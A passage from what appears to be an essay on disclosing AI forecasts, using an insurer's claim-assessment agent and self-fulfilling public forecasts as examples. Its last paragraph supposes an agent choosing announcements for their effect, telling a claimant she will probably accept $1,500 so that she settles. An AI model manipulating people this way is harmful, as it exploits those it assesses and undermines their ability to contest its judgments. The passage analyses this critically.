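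Naito and Shirado studied real people, some of whom one-boxed for five rounds and so kept confirming a forecast fixed in advance. But participants knew only that a forecast existed, not what it was, when they chose. An insurer could test the effect of disclosure by telling a random half of its customers what the agent expects of them and comparing their claims with the other half's.

### Whether people have a right to know

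The best argument for telling people is that forecasts are often wrong about them. The agent with 75% accuracy is wrong about one honest claimant in four. A claimant who knows that the agent predicts she will lie, and why, can send receipts or point out that it has confused her with someone else. She can't do either if she only notices that her payment is late. She also can't exercise Rummens and Cuypers's take-it-or-leave-it control over a forecast she hasn't seen.

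An insurer that visibly treats customers according to its forecasts has already disclosed those forecasts, at least roughly. The insurer may object that disclosure helps cheats, because a claimant who learns that the agent trusts her also learns that she can safely pad her claim, but she can already infer this from being put on the fast track. Keeping quiet about the reasons for the treatment mostly hurts the people the insurer has misjudged. Telling customers which evidence the agent uses is riskier, since some will change that evidence without becoming more honest.

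Disclosure may also change what an undecided claimant does. If she hears that the agent expects her to lie, she may see no point in being honest, or she may be honest out of defiance. The insurer can largely avoid this by telling her after she submits her form but before it makes a final decision. She can still contest the forecast then, but the forecast can't affect what she wrote. This doesn't work as well for regular customers, who will remember the forecast when they make their next claim.

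Waiting to publish a public forecast usually defeats its purpose, because people want to know about a bank run before it happens. A forecaster could publish what would have happened if it had said nothing, but Góis and colleagues warn that people may mistake this for a forecast of what will happen now. It could instead publish several scenarios for different public responses, which is more open, but people may ignore such a complicated message. If several forecasts would come true, a duty to publish an accurate one doesn't determine which to choose. The newspaper should then at least tell its readers that 10% and 90% would both have been correct, and why it chose the one it printed, though this could also change their response.

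The insurer has a similar choice if a claimant would be honest on hearing that the agent trusts her and would pad her claim on hearing that it doesn't. Either announcement would be accurate. Choosing the first seems harmless, since it saves the insurer money and keeps her from lying. But an agent that knows how she responds to its announcements could also tell her that she will probably accept $1,500, and that would come true too. A duty to disclose forecasts would not prevent this, because the disclosure itself makes her settle. A "don't use" rule could prevent it if the rule barred the agent from choosing announcements by their effect on what she accepts.
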